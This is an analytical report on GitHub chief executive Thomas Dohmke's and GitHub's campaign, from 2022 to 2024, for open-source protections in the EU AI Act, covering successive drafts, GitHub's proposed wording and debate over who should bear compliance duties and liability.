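# Thomas Dohmke's campaign for open-source protections in the EU AI Act

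## How the draft AI Act came to reach open-source developers

Thomas Dohmke, a German software developer from East Berlin, was chief executive of GitHub from November 2021 to 2025. GitHub is a Microsoft-owned platform where programmers store, share and jointly edit code. In February 2023 he told policymakers in Brussels that open-source developers should be exempt from the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the EU was then negotiating.

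Open-source developers publish their work, many of them on GitHub, under licences that let anyone use, study, change and share it. In its October 2022 position paper, *EU AI Act*, GitHub counted 83 million developers worldwide, more than 22 million of them in Europe. The first draft of the law, from April 2021, seemed to affect almost none of them. By the summer of 2023, the member states and the European Parliament had each adopted a version that named open-source releases and attached duties to some of them. Lawmakers had started out regulating the uses of AI and later decided to regulate some of the models too, a change that had little to do with hostility to open source.

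### From a shared model to a finished product

Lensa is an app that turns people's photographs into glamorous illustrated portraits. Its makers built it on Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that generates images from written descriptions. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on LAION-5B, an enormous collection of captioned images that the non-profit LAION had put online for anyone to use. To turn the model into an app, someone still had to build a user interface and write the code that takes in a photograph, runs the model and returns a picture.

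In the AI Act debate, the dataset, the code and Stable Diffusion are all called components. Stable Diffusion is also a model, meaning the trained artefact that turns inputs into outputs. Lensa is a system, meaning a model together with the software that makes it usable. GitHub's policy staff divided that software into six layers, from the tools that spread training across many processors up to the user interface, and pointed out that a model alone is not enough to put a system into service. Different people can write each layer, and often they have never met.

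The Lensa example comes from *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a paper that GitHub signed in July 2023 with EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group), LAION and three other organisations, all of them interested parties. A reporter had found that Lensa produced sexualised images of women, and could trace the problem to particular pictures in LAION-5B because the dataset was public. The paper uses the example to argue for openness, and the example does support that argument. But because the fault began in a free dataset and appeared in somebody else's product, it could also support the case for regulating more than the finished product.

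Models and systems are harder to tell apart than the two terms suggest. By mid-2023 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, hosted more than 250,000 of them and about 50,000 demos. Because each demo came with the software needed to run it, a researcher who posted one had arguably posted a small system.

### The Commission's draft: rules for uses

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, grouped uses of AI by how dangerous they were. It proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk uses, such as hiring, would carry the strictest requirements, which included managing risks, documenting the system, arranging for human oversight, and passing a conformity assessment before release. Chatbots and deepfakes would have to be disclosed as AI. Most other uses would carry no new obligations.

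In the draft's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law), which EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* reproduces, the Commission tied the start of these duties to "the placing on the market and putting into service of certain AI systems". Placing on the market means supplying a system in the EU for the first time. Putting into service means supplying it for its first use, or starting to use it oneself. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and takes either step under their own name.

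The Commission's definition covered providers "whether for payment or free of charge", so a volunteer who gave away a finished program for ranking job applicants would have been a provider, just like a company. Most open-source developers fell outside it because they shared components rather than the finished systems the draft regulated. Recital 60 called only for suppliers of software tools and pre-trained models to cooperate "as appropriate" with the providers who used them.

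GitHub and its co-signatories later praised this draft for making clear, as they read it, that the law did not cover components until somebody built them into a high-risk system. That reading is a little generous. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) gives the 2021 definition of an AI system as software that is made with certain listed techniques, including machine learning, and can generate outputs such as content or predictions for objectives that humans define. A trained model with a few lines of code to run it comes close to meeting that definition. The draft had no provision on open source, so developers who felt safe under it were only inferring that it did not cover them.

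### The Council brings in general-purpose AI

The Commission's draft regulated AI according to its use, which left a gap for models with no particular use. The same language model can draft poems, answer customers or rank job applicants, and its developer had few obligations under the draft until somebody chose to use it for ranking applicants. The Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, set out to close that gap. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, national officials discussed a French proposal on 17 May 2022 whose definition of general-purpose AI systems already included open-source releases.

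By September the Council's draft contained the wording that alarmed developers. Article 3(1b) defined a general-purpose system as one that its provider intends for "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, question answering or translation, however it reaches the market, "including as open source software". Article 4a(2) applied the duties even if the provider released only a pre-trained model and left the fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) to the user. This second clause mattered most for open source because it treated a bare model as a system, when under the Commission's draft it had looked like a component.

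Alex Engler had already objected in *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive*, which Brookings, a Washington think tank, published on 24 August 2022. He granted that the Council had reasons to act, since general-purpose models were improving quickly and turning up in more products. Some companies also sold access only through an API, an interface that let customers send in data and get back answers but not examine the model they were building on.

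But Engler argued that open models did not need rules of their own at release, because the Act would apply to them once someone used them for hiring or in a dangerous product. Duties at release, in this view, would mainly discourage people from releasing models. Few institutions could afford to train such models, and Engler feared that large technology companies would come to control the field and that outside researchers would be unable to study what those companies built. One of the article's examples was Bloom, a language model that supports 46 human languages. More than 900 researchers had collaborated on it using a French government supercomputer, which left it more exposed to an EU law than most models.

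The most convincing part of the article deals with the draft's escape routes. The Council exempted models used only for research and development, but open-source developers generally want people to use what they make. It also exempted general-purpose models whose developers ban misuse and manage to prevent it. Nobody who has published a model's files can manage that, since the copies are on other people's machines. Engler's further prediction, that a company facing a disaster would sue the volunteers upstream, is weaker: it was conjecture, with no case behind it. (Google is an unrestricted donor to Brookings, as the article discloses.)

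### An exemption from the Legal Affairs Committee

Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee reached a similar position, probably independently. It adopted its opinion by 17 votes to 1 on 5 September 2022, twelve days after Engler's article, but it had been discussing the Act since January. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) contains the substance of what GitHub requested more than six weeks later in its own paper, where it quoted the committee's wording with approval.

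Under the committee's Article 2(4a), the Act would not apply to open-source AI systems until someone put them into service or made them available for payment, including payment for hosting or technical support. The committee defined open-source AI systems to include trained models and training data. Anyone who sold such a system, or support for it, would replace the original developer as its provider and take on a provider's duties. The original developer would then only have to give the seller the information it needed to comply.

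The scheme was inconsistent because the committee also wanted duties for general-purpose systems, which it defined to include open-source ones. If someone adapted a general-purpose system to a specific purpose, the original provider had to keep meeting requirements on risk management, data and documentation. If a company sold an openly licensed language model as a recruitment tool, for example, the model's developer was exempt under one paragraph of the opinion but still had obligations under another. The committee gave no rule for choosing between the two.

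Such an opinion only advises the committees in charge of a file, and it did not bind the Council. On 6 December 2022 the member states adopted a common position that still covered general-purpose systems and kept the reference to open-source software, but softened the consequences. Creative Commons' *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022) explains that many of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI, but the Commission would decide how in later secondary legislation.

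Open Future's *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems*, an analysis from a European group that campaigns for digital openness, also lists the draft's exceptions: systems solely for research and development, systems that nobody can use in a high-risk way, systems whose provider has explicitly excluded high-risk uses, and providers that are small or medium-sized enterprises. None of these is specific to open source. The last would have exempted a start-up, but it is less clear what would have happened to a group like EleutherAI, whose volunteers worked for nearly three years without a legal entity. A licence that forbids high-risk uses might have helped. Bloom's developers had released it under a licence that restricted its use, but Open Future doubted that anyone could enforce such terms.

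### Parliament exempts components and catches foundation models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council's vote, and Parliament drafted its text in the months that followed. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) links the tougher approach in Parliament's text to releases in that period, including GPT-4 and Microsoft's AI-powered Bing. The committees in charge voted on 11 May 2023. The full Parliament followed on 14 June, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's procedure summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

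The draft's early provisions favored open-source developers. Recital 12a excluded open-source components from the Act if their developers did not supply them commercially. Under recital 12b, developing such components together or posting them on an open repository did not count as placing them on the market. Recital 12c freed developers from any obligation to help companies that later built on their components, but encouraged developers to document their work. Article 2(5e) put the exemption into the Act's operative text, but it did not apply if a provider marketed the component as part of a high-risk system, a prohibited system, or one with transparency duties, such as a chatbot.

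The last sentence of the article then excluded foundation models from the exemption. Parliament defined these as models "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Article 28b set separate duties for their providers, whether a company sold the model as a service or volunteers gave it away under an open-source licence. Providers had to work with independent experts to identify and mitigate risks, govern their training data, measure the resources they consumed, and set up a quality management system. They also had to keep documentation for ten years, a difficult commitment for a project with no office or legal identity.

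By simple count, the exemption covered more than Open Future thought. Open Future doubted that it applied to anything beyond parts that do nothing on their own. GitHub hosted nearly 1.8 million machine-learning repositories in mid-2023, while the July paper's co-signatories estimated that several hundred open models met Parliament's definition of a foundation model. Repositories are a crude unit, but most open-source AI developers plainly did not publish foundation models. However, many of them built on those few hundred models.

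Parliament's text also contained a contradiction. Under recital 12b, posting an open-source component on a repository did not count as placing it on the market, yet Article 28b applied to foundation models released under open-source licences. A recital can guide the reading of an article but cannot override it, so a cautious developer would have assumed that a group that only uploaded such a model had to comply. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023) raised the broader concern that the Act might treat upstream projects "as if they are commercial products or deployed AI systems".

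### Timeline to entry into force

Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission then merged the drafts in closed talks, known in Brussels as a trilogue. Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) describes the result as a mixture, with the Council's term "general purpose" replacing Parliament's "foundation models". Kazeeva dates the open-source exemption to this deal. That is correct for the final form of the Act's article, but the Legal Affairs Committee had proposed an exemption in 2022 and Parliament had adopted one in June 2023. The closing dates below are from Kazeeva, except for Parliament's final vote, which is from the procedure record in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

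| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 17 May 2022 | Member states discuss a French text on general-purpose AI that covers open-source releases |
| 24 August 2022 | Brookings publishes Engler's article |
| 5 September 2022 | Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee adopts its opinion |
| 20 October 2022 | GitHub publishes its position paper |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its common position |
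| February 2023 | Dohmke speaks in Brussels |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| July 2023 | GitHub and five other organisations publish their joint paper |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and the Council reach a provisional agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament votes on the final text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |

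## What Dohmke and GitHub asked for, 2022 to 2024

GitHub published its position paper, with no named author, on 20 October 2022, while national governments were still revising the Council's draft. Much of the paper is replacement wording for particular clauses, so readers can work out fairly precisely who would have been exempt. That is harder with the speech Dohmke gave in Brussels about fifteen weeks later, because the request is only two sentences long.

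### Five recommendations

GitHub first asked for a new sentence in recital 6, which explained what the draft meant by an AI system. Under that sentence, code and models, including pre-trained models, would not count as AI systems if they were "incapable of producing outputs directly". The word "directly" matters because a file of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) does nothing until a program loads it, so it would have fallen outside the Act. It is less clear whether the Act would have covered a repository that pairs the weights with a short script for running them.

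GitHub also proposed rewording recital 60, in which the Commission called on component suppliers to cooperate with providers. GitHub's version referred to "commercial supply" and to cooperation "proportionate to risk", and would largely have excluded volunteers.

The second recommendation concerned GitHub itself. The Council's draft put duties on distributors, meaning anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who made an AI system available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. GitHub, a business that hosts other people's software, came close to fitting that definition. The company compared itself to a logistics firm that carries components between businesses. It proposed no separate wording because it thought the new sentence in recital 6 would solve the problem, since nobody is distributing an AI system if the hosted code is not one. But people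 can also post complete systems on GitHub, and the sentence would not have covered those.

Third, GitHub proposed widening the exemption for research and development in the Council's Article 2(7) by adding "including the sharing of free and open source software code and AI models". This would have been a large change, because publishing such a model would have counted as part of researching it, regardless of who published it or why. A company that released a model to win customers for its other products could also have relied on the exemption.

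The fourth request was to delete Article 4a(2), which applied the general-purpose duties to models that were only pre-trained. GitHub argued that fine-tuning is a form of development, because it changes the model by exposing it to more data, so a model still awaiting it is unfinished. The request began "If Title IA remains", which suggests that GitHub would have preferred to drop Title IA, the whole part of the draft on general-purpose systems. GitHub thought the proposed AI Liability Directive, which dealt with claims for damage, was sufficient for pre-trained models. It expected the directive to make companies choose well-documented components, because a court could presume that a company's fault had caused the harm.

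Finally, GitHub wanted lawmakers to delete the mention of open source from the Council's definition of general-purpose systems, and to exempt open-source AI systems until someone put them into service or sold them. It took most of the wording from the Legal Affairs Committee. It also said the exemption should not create a "perverse incentive" to release a system openly just to escape regulation.

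The first and last recommendations are somewhat inconsistent. GitHub asked lawmakers to state that a pre-trained model is not an AI system, but it also endorsed the committee's definition of "open source AI systems", which expressly includes trained models. A developer who uploaded a model would have been exempt either way, but a court deciding what else in the Act applied to models would have had two possible answers.

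### What GitHub changed in the committee's text

GitHub called the committee's text "encouraging". The opinion, as the European Parliament published it, exempted an open-source system until somebody put it into service or made it available on the market in return for payment. GitHub inserted "as a high risk AI system or" after "on the market".

Those seven words narrowed the exemption. Under the committee's wording, the volunteer who gives away a program for ranking job applicants might have been exempt because no money changes hands, depending on how a court understood "put into service". Under GitHub's wording, the Act covers the program. GitHub said it wanted high-risk systems to stay within the Act whether or not the activity was commercial.

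It credited the idea to Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who had drafted the committee's opinion. Voss had considered a version in which the exemption ended when open-source software became part of a high-risk system, or when someone sold support for such a system. Charging for a low-risk system would not have ended it. The committee's version depended on payment and did not mention high risk. GitHub combined the two versions so that either payment or high risk would end the exemption, which on this point made its request narrower than either source.

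GitHub proposed a matching change to Article 23a. Under the committee's version, anyone who charged for an open-source system or its support took over the provider's duties. GitHub's version added anyone who supplied "a high-risk AI system derived from Free and Open Source AI software", whether or not they charged for it.

The committee still expected the original developers to inform the new provider. GitHub also proposed adding a paragraph, again based on Voss's text, under which the original developers "shall not have any duty to collaborate towards the provider". A company that built a recruitment tool on a volunteer project would have had to rely on whatever documentation the volunteers had chosen to publish.

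### Dohmke's speech in Brussels

Dohmke took up the subject on 3 February 2023 at the EU Open Source Policy Summit. The host's agenda, OpenForum Europe's *The EU Open Source Policy Summit 2023* (2023), lists him for a fifteen-minute keynote after lunch. The programme also included two ministerial addresses and one by video from Johannes Hahn, a European commissioner. The setting was friendly, as OpenForum Europe listed GitHub as one of two gold sponsors, and a panel that morning had discussed how lawmakers harm open source by accident, with the AI Act among its examples.

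GitHub published the prepared text online as *Europe's chance to be a leader in the age of AI*. Dohmke introduced himself as a developer who was used to developer conferences and knew hardly anyone in the room. "It's my first time giving remarks on any public policy, ever," he said. He talked about growing up in Marzahn, on the eastern side of the Berlin Wall, and about the sceptics who had bet against open source in the 1990s. He spent most of the rest arguing for European optimism. He cited a 2021 estimate that open-source software contributed up to €95 billion to the EU's GDP, and said open-source AI was starting to undermine the belief that only the United States and China could lead in technology.

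His main example was the image generator Stable Diffusion. Researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich had released it the previous August with support from two companies, a German non-profit and an open-source collaborative. (Dohmke did not name the last two, presumably LAION and EleutherAI, which both later signed GitHub's letters.) Training had required thousands of processors and cost more than €500,000. Other developers then adapted the published model to run on a smartphone.

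Stable Diffusion is a good example of what happens after a release, since strangers improved the model without anyone's permission. It is less typical of the work of the people Dohmke went on to describe, who were volunteers, often with two jobs and no compliance department, because two companies had helped to release it and its training cost more than most volunteers could pay.

Near the end, Dohmke said, "I believe that open source developers should be exempt from the AI Act." A few sentences later, he added, "The compliance burden should fall on entities shipping products." He made no exception for high-risk uses or for open-source systems that somebody sells, and he did not mention general-purpose models.

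The online text of the speech links to GitHub's position paper at the top, but Dohmke asked for considerably more in the speech than GitHub did in the paper. The paper would exempt code, models, the act of sharing them and, for a time, open-source systems, while Dohmke would exempt all open-source developers. On the plain meaning of the speech, the volunteer with the free program for ranking applicants would have no duties. Under GitHub's edits to the committee's text, the same volunteer would have had the full duties of a high-risk provider.

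This can be overstated, since Dohmke was giving a short speech and perhaps expected anyone drafting law to follow the link. In July 2023 GitHub described the speech as building on its recommendations for "a tailored exemption". That phrase describes the paper fairly, but the speech did not tailor the exemption. Its reference to "entities shipping products" only suggests where a limit might go.

### The April 2023 letter

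By 23 March, Parliament's negotiators had a draft exemption for open-source components, and GitHub turned to what the exemption left out. In April, GitHub, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, LAION, OpenForum Europe, Wikimedia, Creative Commons and Open Future wrote to four members of the Parliament, including Voss. Their letter, which Open Future hosts as *AI Act open source exemption*, went through the draft exemption's limits. Those limits were much the same as the ones Parliament adopted in June.

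The signatories called much of this "well-reasoned" and objected only to the treatment of general-purpose systems. They wanted Parliament to delete one sentence, which denied the exemption to "fundamental general purpose AI models". So two months after Dohmke asked for open-source developers to be exempt, GitHub signed a letter accepting that the Act should apply to many of them.

That draft defined commercial activity broadly. A developer could fall under the definition by charging for a component (except in transactions between micro-enterprises), charging for technical support, making money from other services on a software platform, or using personal data for most purposes other than improving the software. The signatories did not ask Parliament to narrow the definition, but they welcomed the assurance that sharing components on GitHub or Hugging Face would not count as putting an AI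 system on the market. GitHub had been seeking that assurance since October.

The letter's signatories used EleutherAI to illustrate the burden the disputed sentence would impose. EleutherAI had recently released 154 models for each of 16 designs, which the signatories calculated would mean nearly 2,500 entries in the EU's database. The exact total is 2,464, but it depends on what counts as a model. In the coalition's July paper, EleutherAI and its partners described the same release as 16 language models with 154 intermediate checkpoints each, meaning copies saved partway through training. They maintained that checkpoints "are models in themselves", which is technically true, since each one runs. A regulator might still have accepted 16 entries. Even 16 would have been a nuisance for a small non-profit that did not deploy its models, and the signatories could have based their argument on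 that number.

### Foundation models in two tiers

Parliament kept the sentence, with "foundation models" in place of the earlier term, and adopted its position in June. GitHub then softened its request again. In a *Fortune* article of 17 July, *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence*, the company's chief legal officer, Shelley McKinley (2023), praised Parliament's "risk-based exemption for open-source developers" and urged negotiators to keep it in the final law. She did not ask for open foundation models to be exempt from the requirements for foundation models, but wrote that it was unclear how open-source developers, academics and non-profits could comply with duties designed for products. She argued that any requirements should be feasible and match the risk of the model.

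The coalition's paper followed on 26 July. Its six signatories included EleutherAI and GitHub, but not OpenForum Europe or Wikimedia this time. They addressed it to the trilogue and made five requests. Two were meant to clarify the exemption Parliament had already adopted. The signatories asked for a definition of "AI component", a term Parliament had used without explaining, and a clear statement that developing components together and posting them in public repositories did not bring developers under the Act.

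The coalition also supported Parliament's proposal to create an AI Office to oversee the law, and hoped the office would consult open-source developers as it worked out how the Act applied to them.

The request on research was narrower. Parliament had exempted research and testing before release, but not "testing in real world conditions". Researchers often put a demo of a new model online so that outsiders can try it and report problems, and the coalition feared that this would count as real-world testing. It acknowledged that lawmakers were trying to close a loophole, and asked them to permit limited testing of this kind. Parliament would have let such testing go ahead, but without the research exemption. Tech Brew's *Open-source stakeholders want EU AI Act edit access* (2023) therefore overstates the clause when it describes it as a proposed ban on red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts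 to find a model's weaknesses.

The last request was the important one. In April GitHub and its allies had wanted open general-purpose models to share in the exemption. Now they accepted that some of Parliament's duties for foundation models were "both justified and structurally aligned" with open-source development, and proposed to divide Article 28b into two tiers. The baseline would consist of four provisions:

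- (2a), on identifying and reducing risks
- (2b), on the governance of training data
- (2e), on technical documentation
- (4), on transparency for generative models

The remaining duties, including the quality management system and the ten-year archive, would apply only to models that their developers supplied commercially or that passed a threshold. The coalition left it to the AI Office to decide what the threshold should measure and to review it from time to time.

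Accepting (2a) was a concession, because the coalition had complained earlier in the same paper that the provision might force developers to hire outside auditors, which it considered expensive and, for many models, unnecessary.

The baseline the coalition had conceded covered only foundation models "put into service or made available on the market". The coalition had also asked lawmakers to declare that posting a component in a public repository was neither of those things, and a model is a component. If negotiators had granted both requests as written, a group that only uploaded a foundation model could have argued that even the baseline did not apply to it. The coalition may not have intended this, since elsewhere it wrote of requirements for "all foundation models" without qualification. When Tech Brew quoted the proposal, it replaced "put into service" with an ellipsis, so the baseline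 seemed to cover every foundation model.

### Who carried on the campaign

Peter Cihon, GitHub's senior policy manager, presented the July paper to the press. He told Tech Brew that the coalition had based its recommendations on Parliament's exemption and wanted to improve it. He traced the open-source community's interest in EU law to the 2019 Copyright Directive, which he called a "wake-up call". After many people in the community got involved, the directive's drafters distinguished platforms for open-source collaboration from platforms that host copyrighted content. GitHub's second recommendation in 2022 had sought similar treatment for code-sharing platforms under the AI Act.

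McKinley was still working on the subject after the Act entered into force. In September 2024 an interviewer for Tech Brew's *How big new AI regulatory pushes could affect open source* (2024) asked her whether the law did enough for open-source AI. "I think that still remains to be seen," she replied. She was glad the Act contained something on open source, but said that much of the detailed guidance did not yet exist and that GitHub would try to make sure developers could follow it. By then GitHub was no longer asking for changes to the text.

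Dohmke seems to have said little more in public about the exemption. He gave an interview at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, in June 2023, around the time of Parliament's vote. The interviewer, O'Brien (2023), in *Viva Tech*, paraphrased him as worrying that a rush to regulate AI would leave Europe behind. The paraphrase does not mention open source. If it is accurate, this complaint was broader than his February one, when he had presented the Act as an opportunity for Europe provided that lawmakers got it right.

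In January 2024, between the provisional agreement and Parliament's final vote, Greg Williams of *WIRED* interviewed Dohmke at a conference in Munich. The organiser, DLD, lists the interview but gives no remarks on regulation. That October, Dohmke discussed Europe's prospects at TEDAI Vienna. The published description of the talk, *Can Europe win the age of AI?* (Dohmke, 2024), mentions three shifts that would help the continent thrive, but not the AI Act.

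There is no known public record of Dohmke visiting Brussels again over the Act or meeting EU officials about it, though private meetings may have gone unrecorded. But when GitHub listed its efforts in July 2023, including the position paper, the spring letter and McKinley's article, it credited its chief executive only with the February speech.

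## Whether duties belong with the companies that ship products

Dohmke said in Brussels that "the compliance burden should fall on entities shipping products," and much of GitHub's argument about the AI Act depends on that claim. Compliance is the work a law requires before any harm occurs, such as assessing risks and keeping records, and a regulator checks it. Liability is about who pays after someone is harmed, which courts usually decide. A company that meets every requirement can still owe damages, and an injured person can sue a volunteer who had no compliance duties.

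Under the Act, an entity that ships a product is usually a provider, not a deployer. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on an open model and sells it to a supermarket chain that uses it to sort applicants, the firm is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. McKinley was more exact than Dohmke when she assigned compliance to "entities that incorporate open source components in A.I. applications".

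Dohmke did not mention liability. GitHub's Peter Cihon added it in an interview in July 2023, when he said that a company that builds open source into its product takes on the liability, and that AI should work the same way. GitHub never set out the whole argument as a list, but its papers and speeches rely on four claims:

1. Open-source developers are mostly people without compliance staff.
2. The company that ships a product can control its risks.
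3. EU law already treats ordinary software this way.
4. Liability law covers what the compliance rules leave out.

### Who the developers are

The July 2023 paper by EleutherAI and its partners has the best evidence on who publishes open-source AI. Of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub, nine belonged to individuals, nine to academic organisations and start-ups, and two to large technology companies. The sample is small, and it groups universities with start-ups, some of which have investors and lawyers. It also includes projects of every kind, so a popular interface counts as much as a model.

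The paper is more convincing on why particular duties do not suit volunteers. A quality management system requires staff who know both the law and the technology, and a volunteer group rarely has them. It also requires a finished product to determine which standards apply, and a research model has no such product. Developers who train on borrowed computers cannot accurately log the energy they use, because only the owner of the machines can measure it. Outside auditors cost money, and a ten-year archive needs someone to maintain it for the full ten years. The coalition's weakest evidence came earlier, in the April 2023 letter hosted by Open Future. The letter arrived at nearly 2,500 database entries by counting EleutherAI's saved checkpoints as separate models.

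Little of this applies to companies such as Amazon and Mistral, which in 2026 released the weights of their models Ergo and Large 4 for anyone to download. Whether either release counts as "open source" depends on its licence and what else the company publishes. But companies with legal departments now release some of the leading models that volunteers build on.

Cihon had acknowledged in 2023 that open-source developers include students, hobbyists and employees of non-profits, start-ups and large companies. Dohmke's speech implied that everyone who chooses an open-source licence should be exempt, but a lack of staff is a good reason to exempt only those developers who are short of staff. A test based on size or commercial purpose would fit the evidence better, and the coalition's two-tier proposal came close to one.

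### What the shipping company can control

A company that sells a recruitment tool decides what the tool is for. It can test the model on real job applications, filter the outputs, switch models or cancel the launch. The person who uploaded the model can do none of this and may not know the tool exists. Adam Leon Smith, who chaired an advisory group at BCS, a British professional body for computing, told Morrison (2023), in *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?*, that regulation "should focus on the use of AI not the creation of it".

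But companies need information to control a product, and the coalition's own paper weakens the argument on this point. EleutherAI and its partners observed that source code is usually enough to explain how traditional software behaves, but that understanding an AI system also requires knowing how its developers trained it. Lensa's makers could have filtered the app's sexualised pictures, but removing the offending images from the training data would have required someone to retrain Stable Diffusion at great expense.

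LAION had at least published the data. When a developer withholds it, a company that builds on the model cannot look for the cause of a fault, and GitHub wanted developers to have no duty to help. The Act as adopted also excuses many open-source suppliers from sharing information. GitHub's best answer is that a company can cheaply fine-tune an open model to correct many faults itself, which is harder for the customer of a closed service. But the company can do this only for the faults it finds.

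Misuse by individuals is a more serious problem for the argument, because it may involve no product or company. ETCentric's *EU’s AI Act Could Present Dangers for Open-Source Coders* recounts that Stable Diffusion's developers released it under a licence that prohibited certain content, and people soon used it to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home for private purposes ships nothing and is not a deployer under the Act, whose definition covers only professional use. If only companies that ship products have duties, nobody has a duty to prevent this misuse.

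Stricter licences would not solve this. Amanda Brock, who runs the British open-source body OpenUK, told Morrison that acceptable-use policies are incompatible with open-source licensing, which lets anyone use the code for any purpose. Developers also cannot recall a model after discovering a danger, because old copies keep working even if they publish a safer version.

Security flaws in ordinary software differ from deliberate deepfakes because someone who makes deepfakes on purpose doesn't want to install a fix. GitHub's *Making the Cyber Resilience Act work for open source software developers* (2023) blames downstream companies for being too slow to install fixes that open-source communities had already written. Its example is Equifax, the credit-reporting company, which failed to apply an available fix in time and in 2017 leaked sensitive data on nearly 150 million people. This is a strong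 case for putting duties on the company, since it only had to install the fix.

Harm can also occur before a product ships. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing. A duty that starts only when a product ships would come too late for such cases.

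### Carrier's objection about accountability

Ryan Carrier, chief executive of the AI certification body ForHumanity, told Morrison that the open-source approach was an "excuse to take no responsibility and no accountability". This is an unfair judgement of the motives of groups like EleutherAI, which documented its training data in detail. Carrier also had an interest in the matter, since a certification body gains when the law makes companies prove that they comply.

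Carrier's practical point is better. He expected that companies with a duty to comply could no longer rely on tools without sufficient warranties and indemnities. If the law puts every duty on the firm that sells the recruitment tool, as Dohmke wanted, the firm's lawyers will ask the model's developers for guarantees. Volunteers cannot give them, so the firm will buy a model from a supplier that can. The open-source project will lose users even though the duty never applied to it. Carrier thought open-source communities could continue if they found a way to take on accountability and liability themselves.

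The history of ordinary software counts against this prediction, because companies have been willing to use free code without a guarantee. In its paper on the Cyber Resilience Act, GitHub notes that open-source licences disclaim all warranty, yet 97% of code bases include open-source components. Carrier's worry is more plausible for high-risk AI, because the provider has to account for the training data and can't learn where it came from by examining a model's weights.

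Cihon did not answer Carrier in Morrison's article, but in his own interview that month he rejected the idea that open source was incompatible with safe AI. He said that open-source communities had pioneered model documentation and auditing, and that spam and phishing had not led policymakers to ban email or open-source web servers. This is a good reply to a proposed ban, but Parliament had proposed duties on developers. It also does not settle who is accountable, because documentation helps other people find a fault but does not oblige anyone to fix it.

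### How EU law treats ordinary software

GitHub often pointed to two other EU laws that were under negotiation at the same time. Both now exist, and both largely support it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices. According to its recitals, these cover open-source software only if somebody supplies it commercially. A component meant for other companies' products is covered only if its original maker earns money from it. A company that builds a free component into its product must exercise due diligence, for example by checking that the component gets regular security updates or searching for it in a public vulnerability database. If the company finds a flaw, it should tell the maintainers, fix the flaw and, where applicable, share the fix with them. These duties to volunteer maintainers go beyond what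 GitHub had asked for in the AI Act.

The exemption depends on money, though, rather than the licence. A developer who charges for open-source software can have a manufacturer's full duties. Foundations and other organisations that give lasting support to projects intended for commercial use have some lighter duties as "stewards", even if they sell nothing. Both rules are stricter than a blanket exemption for open-source developers.

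In one respect, GitHub sought a narrower exemption for AI than the Cyber Resilience Act gives to software generally. That act's main requirements do not apply to a volunteer who gives away a program for ranking job applicants and earns nothing from it. Under the wording GitHub proposed for the AI Act in 2022, the same program would have counted as a high-risk system even though it was free.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage from defective products even if the manufacturers were not at fault. It counts software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers, but excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Much as Cihon described, if a manufacturer builds such software into a product and a defect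 in that software causes damage, the injured person can claim from the manufacturer but not, under this directive, from the software's developers.

Commercial developers upstream get no such protection. A start-up that sells a defective model to the maker of a medical device can be liable alongside the maker, and an injured patient may claim the full amount from either. The maker can agree by contract not to recover the money from a small software company, but that agreement does not affect the patient's claim. A licence that disclaims liability does not affect the claim either, because the directive forbids contract terms that limit what an injured person can claim.

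EU software law therefore supports GitHub's position on volunteers but contradicts Dohmke's broader wording on everyone else. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because due diligence differs in practice. A company can look up a code library's known vulnerabilities in a database, but it will probably have to run its own tests to learn whether a model treats women's applications differently.

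### What the withdrawn liability directive would have added

GitHub's 2022 claim that liability law was enough for general-purpose models relied on the AI Liability Directive, which was still a proposal.

The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes the proposed directive's two main tools. Courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the harm unless the defendant proved otherwise, and they could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Axel Voss, whose drafting GitHub had borrowed for its AI Act proposals, led Parliament's work on the directive. The internal market committee thought it premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025 because it foresaw no agreement, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

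The Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data. Claimants can obtain evidence from the manufacturer. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. About four months before that date, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing them into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

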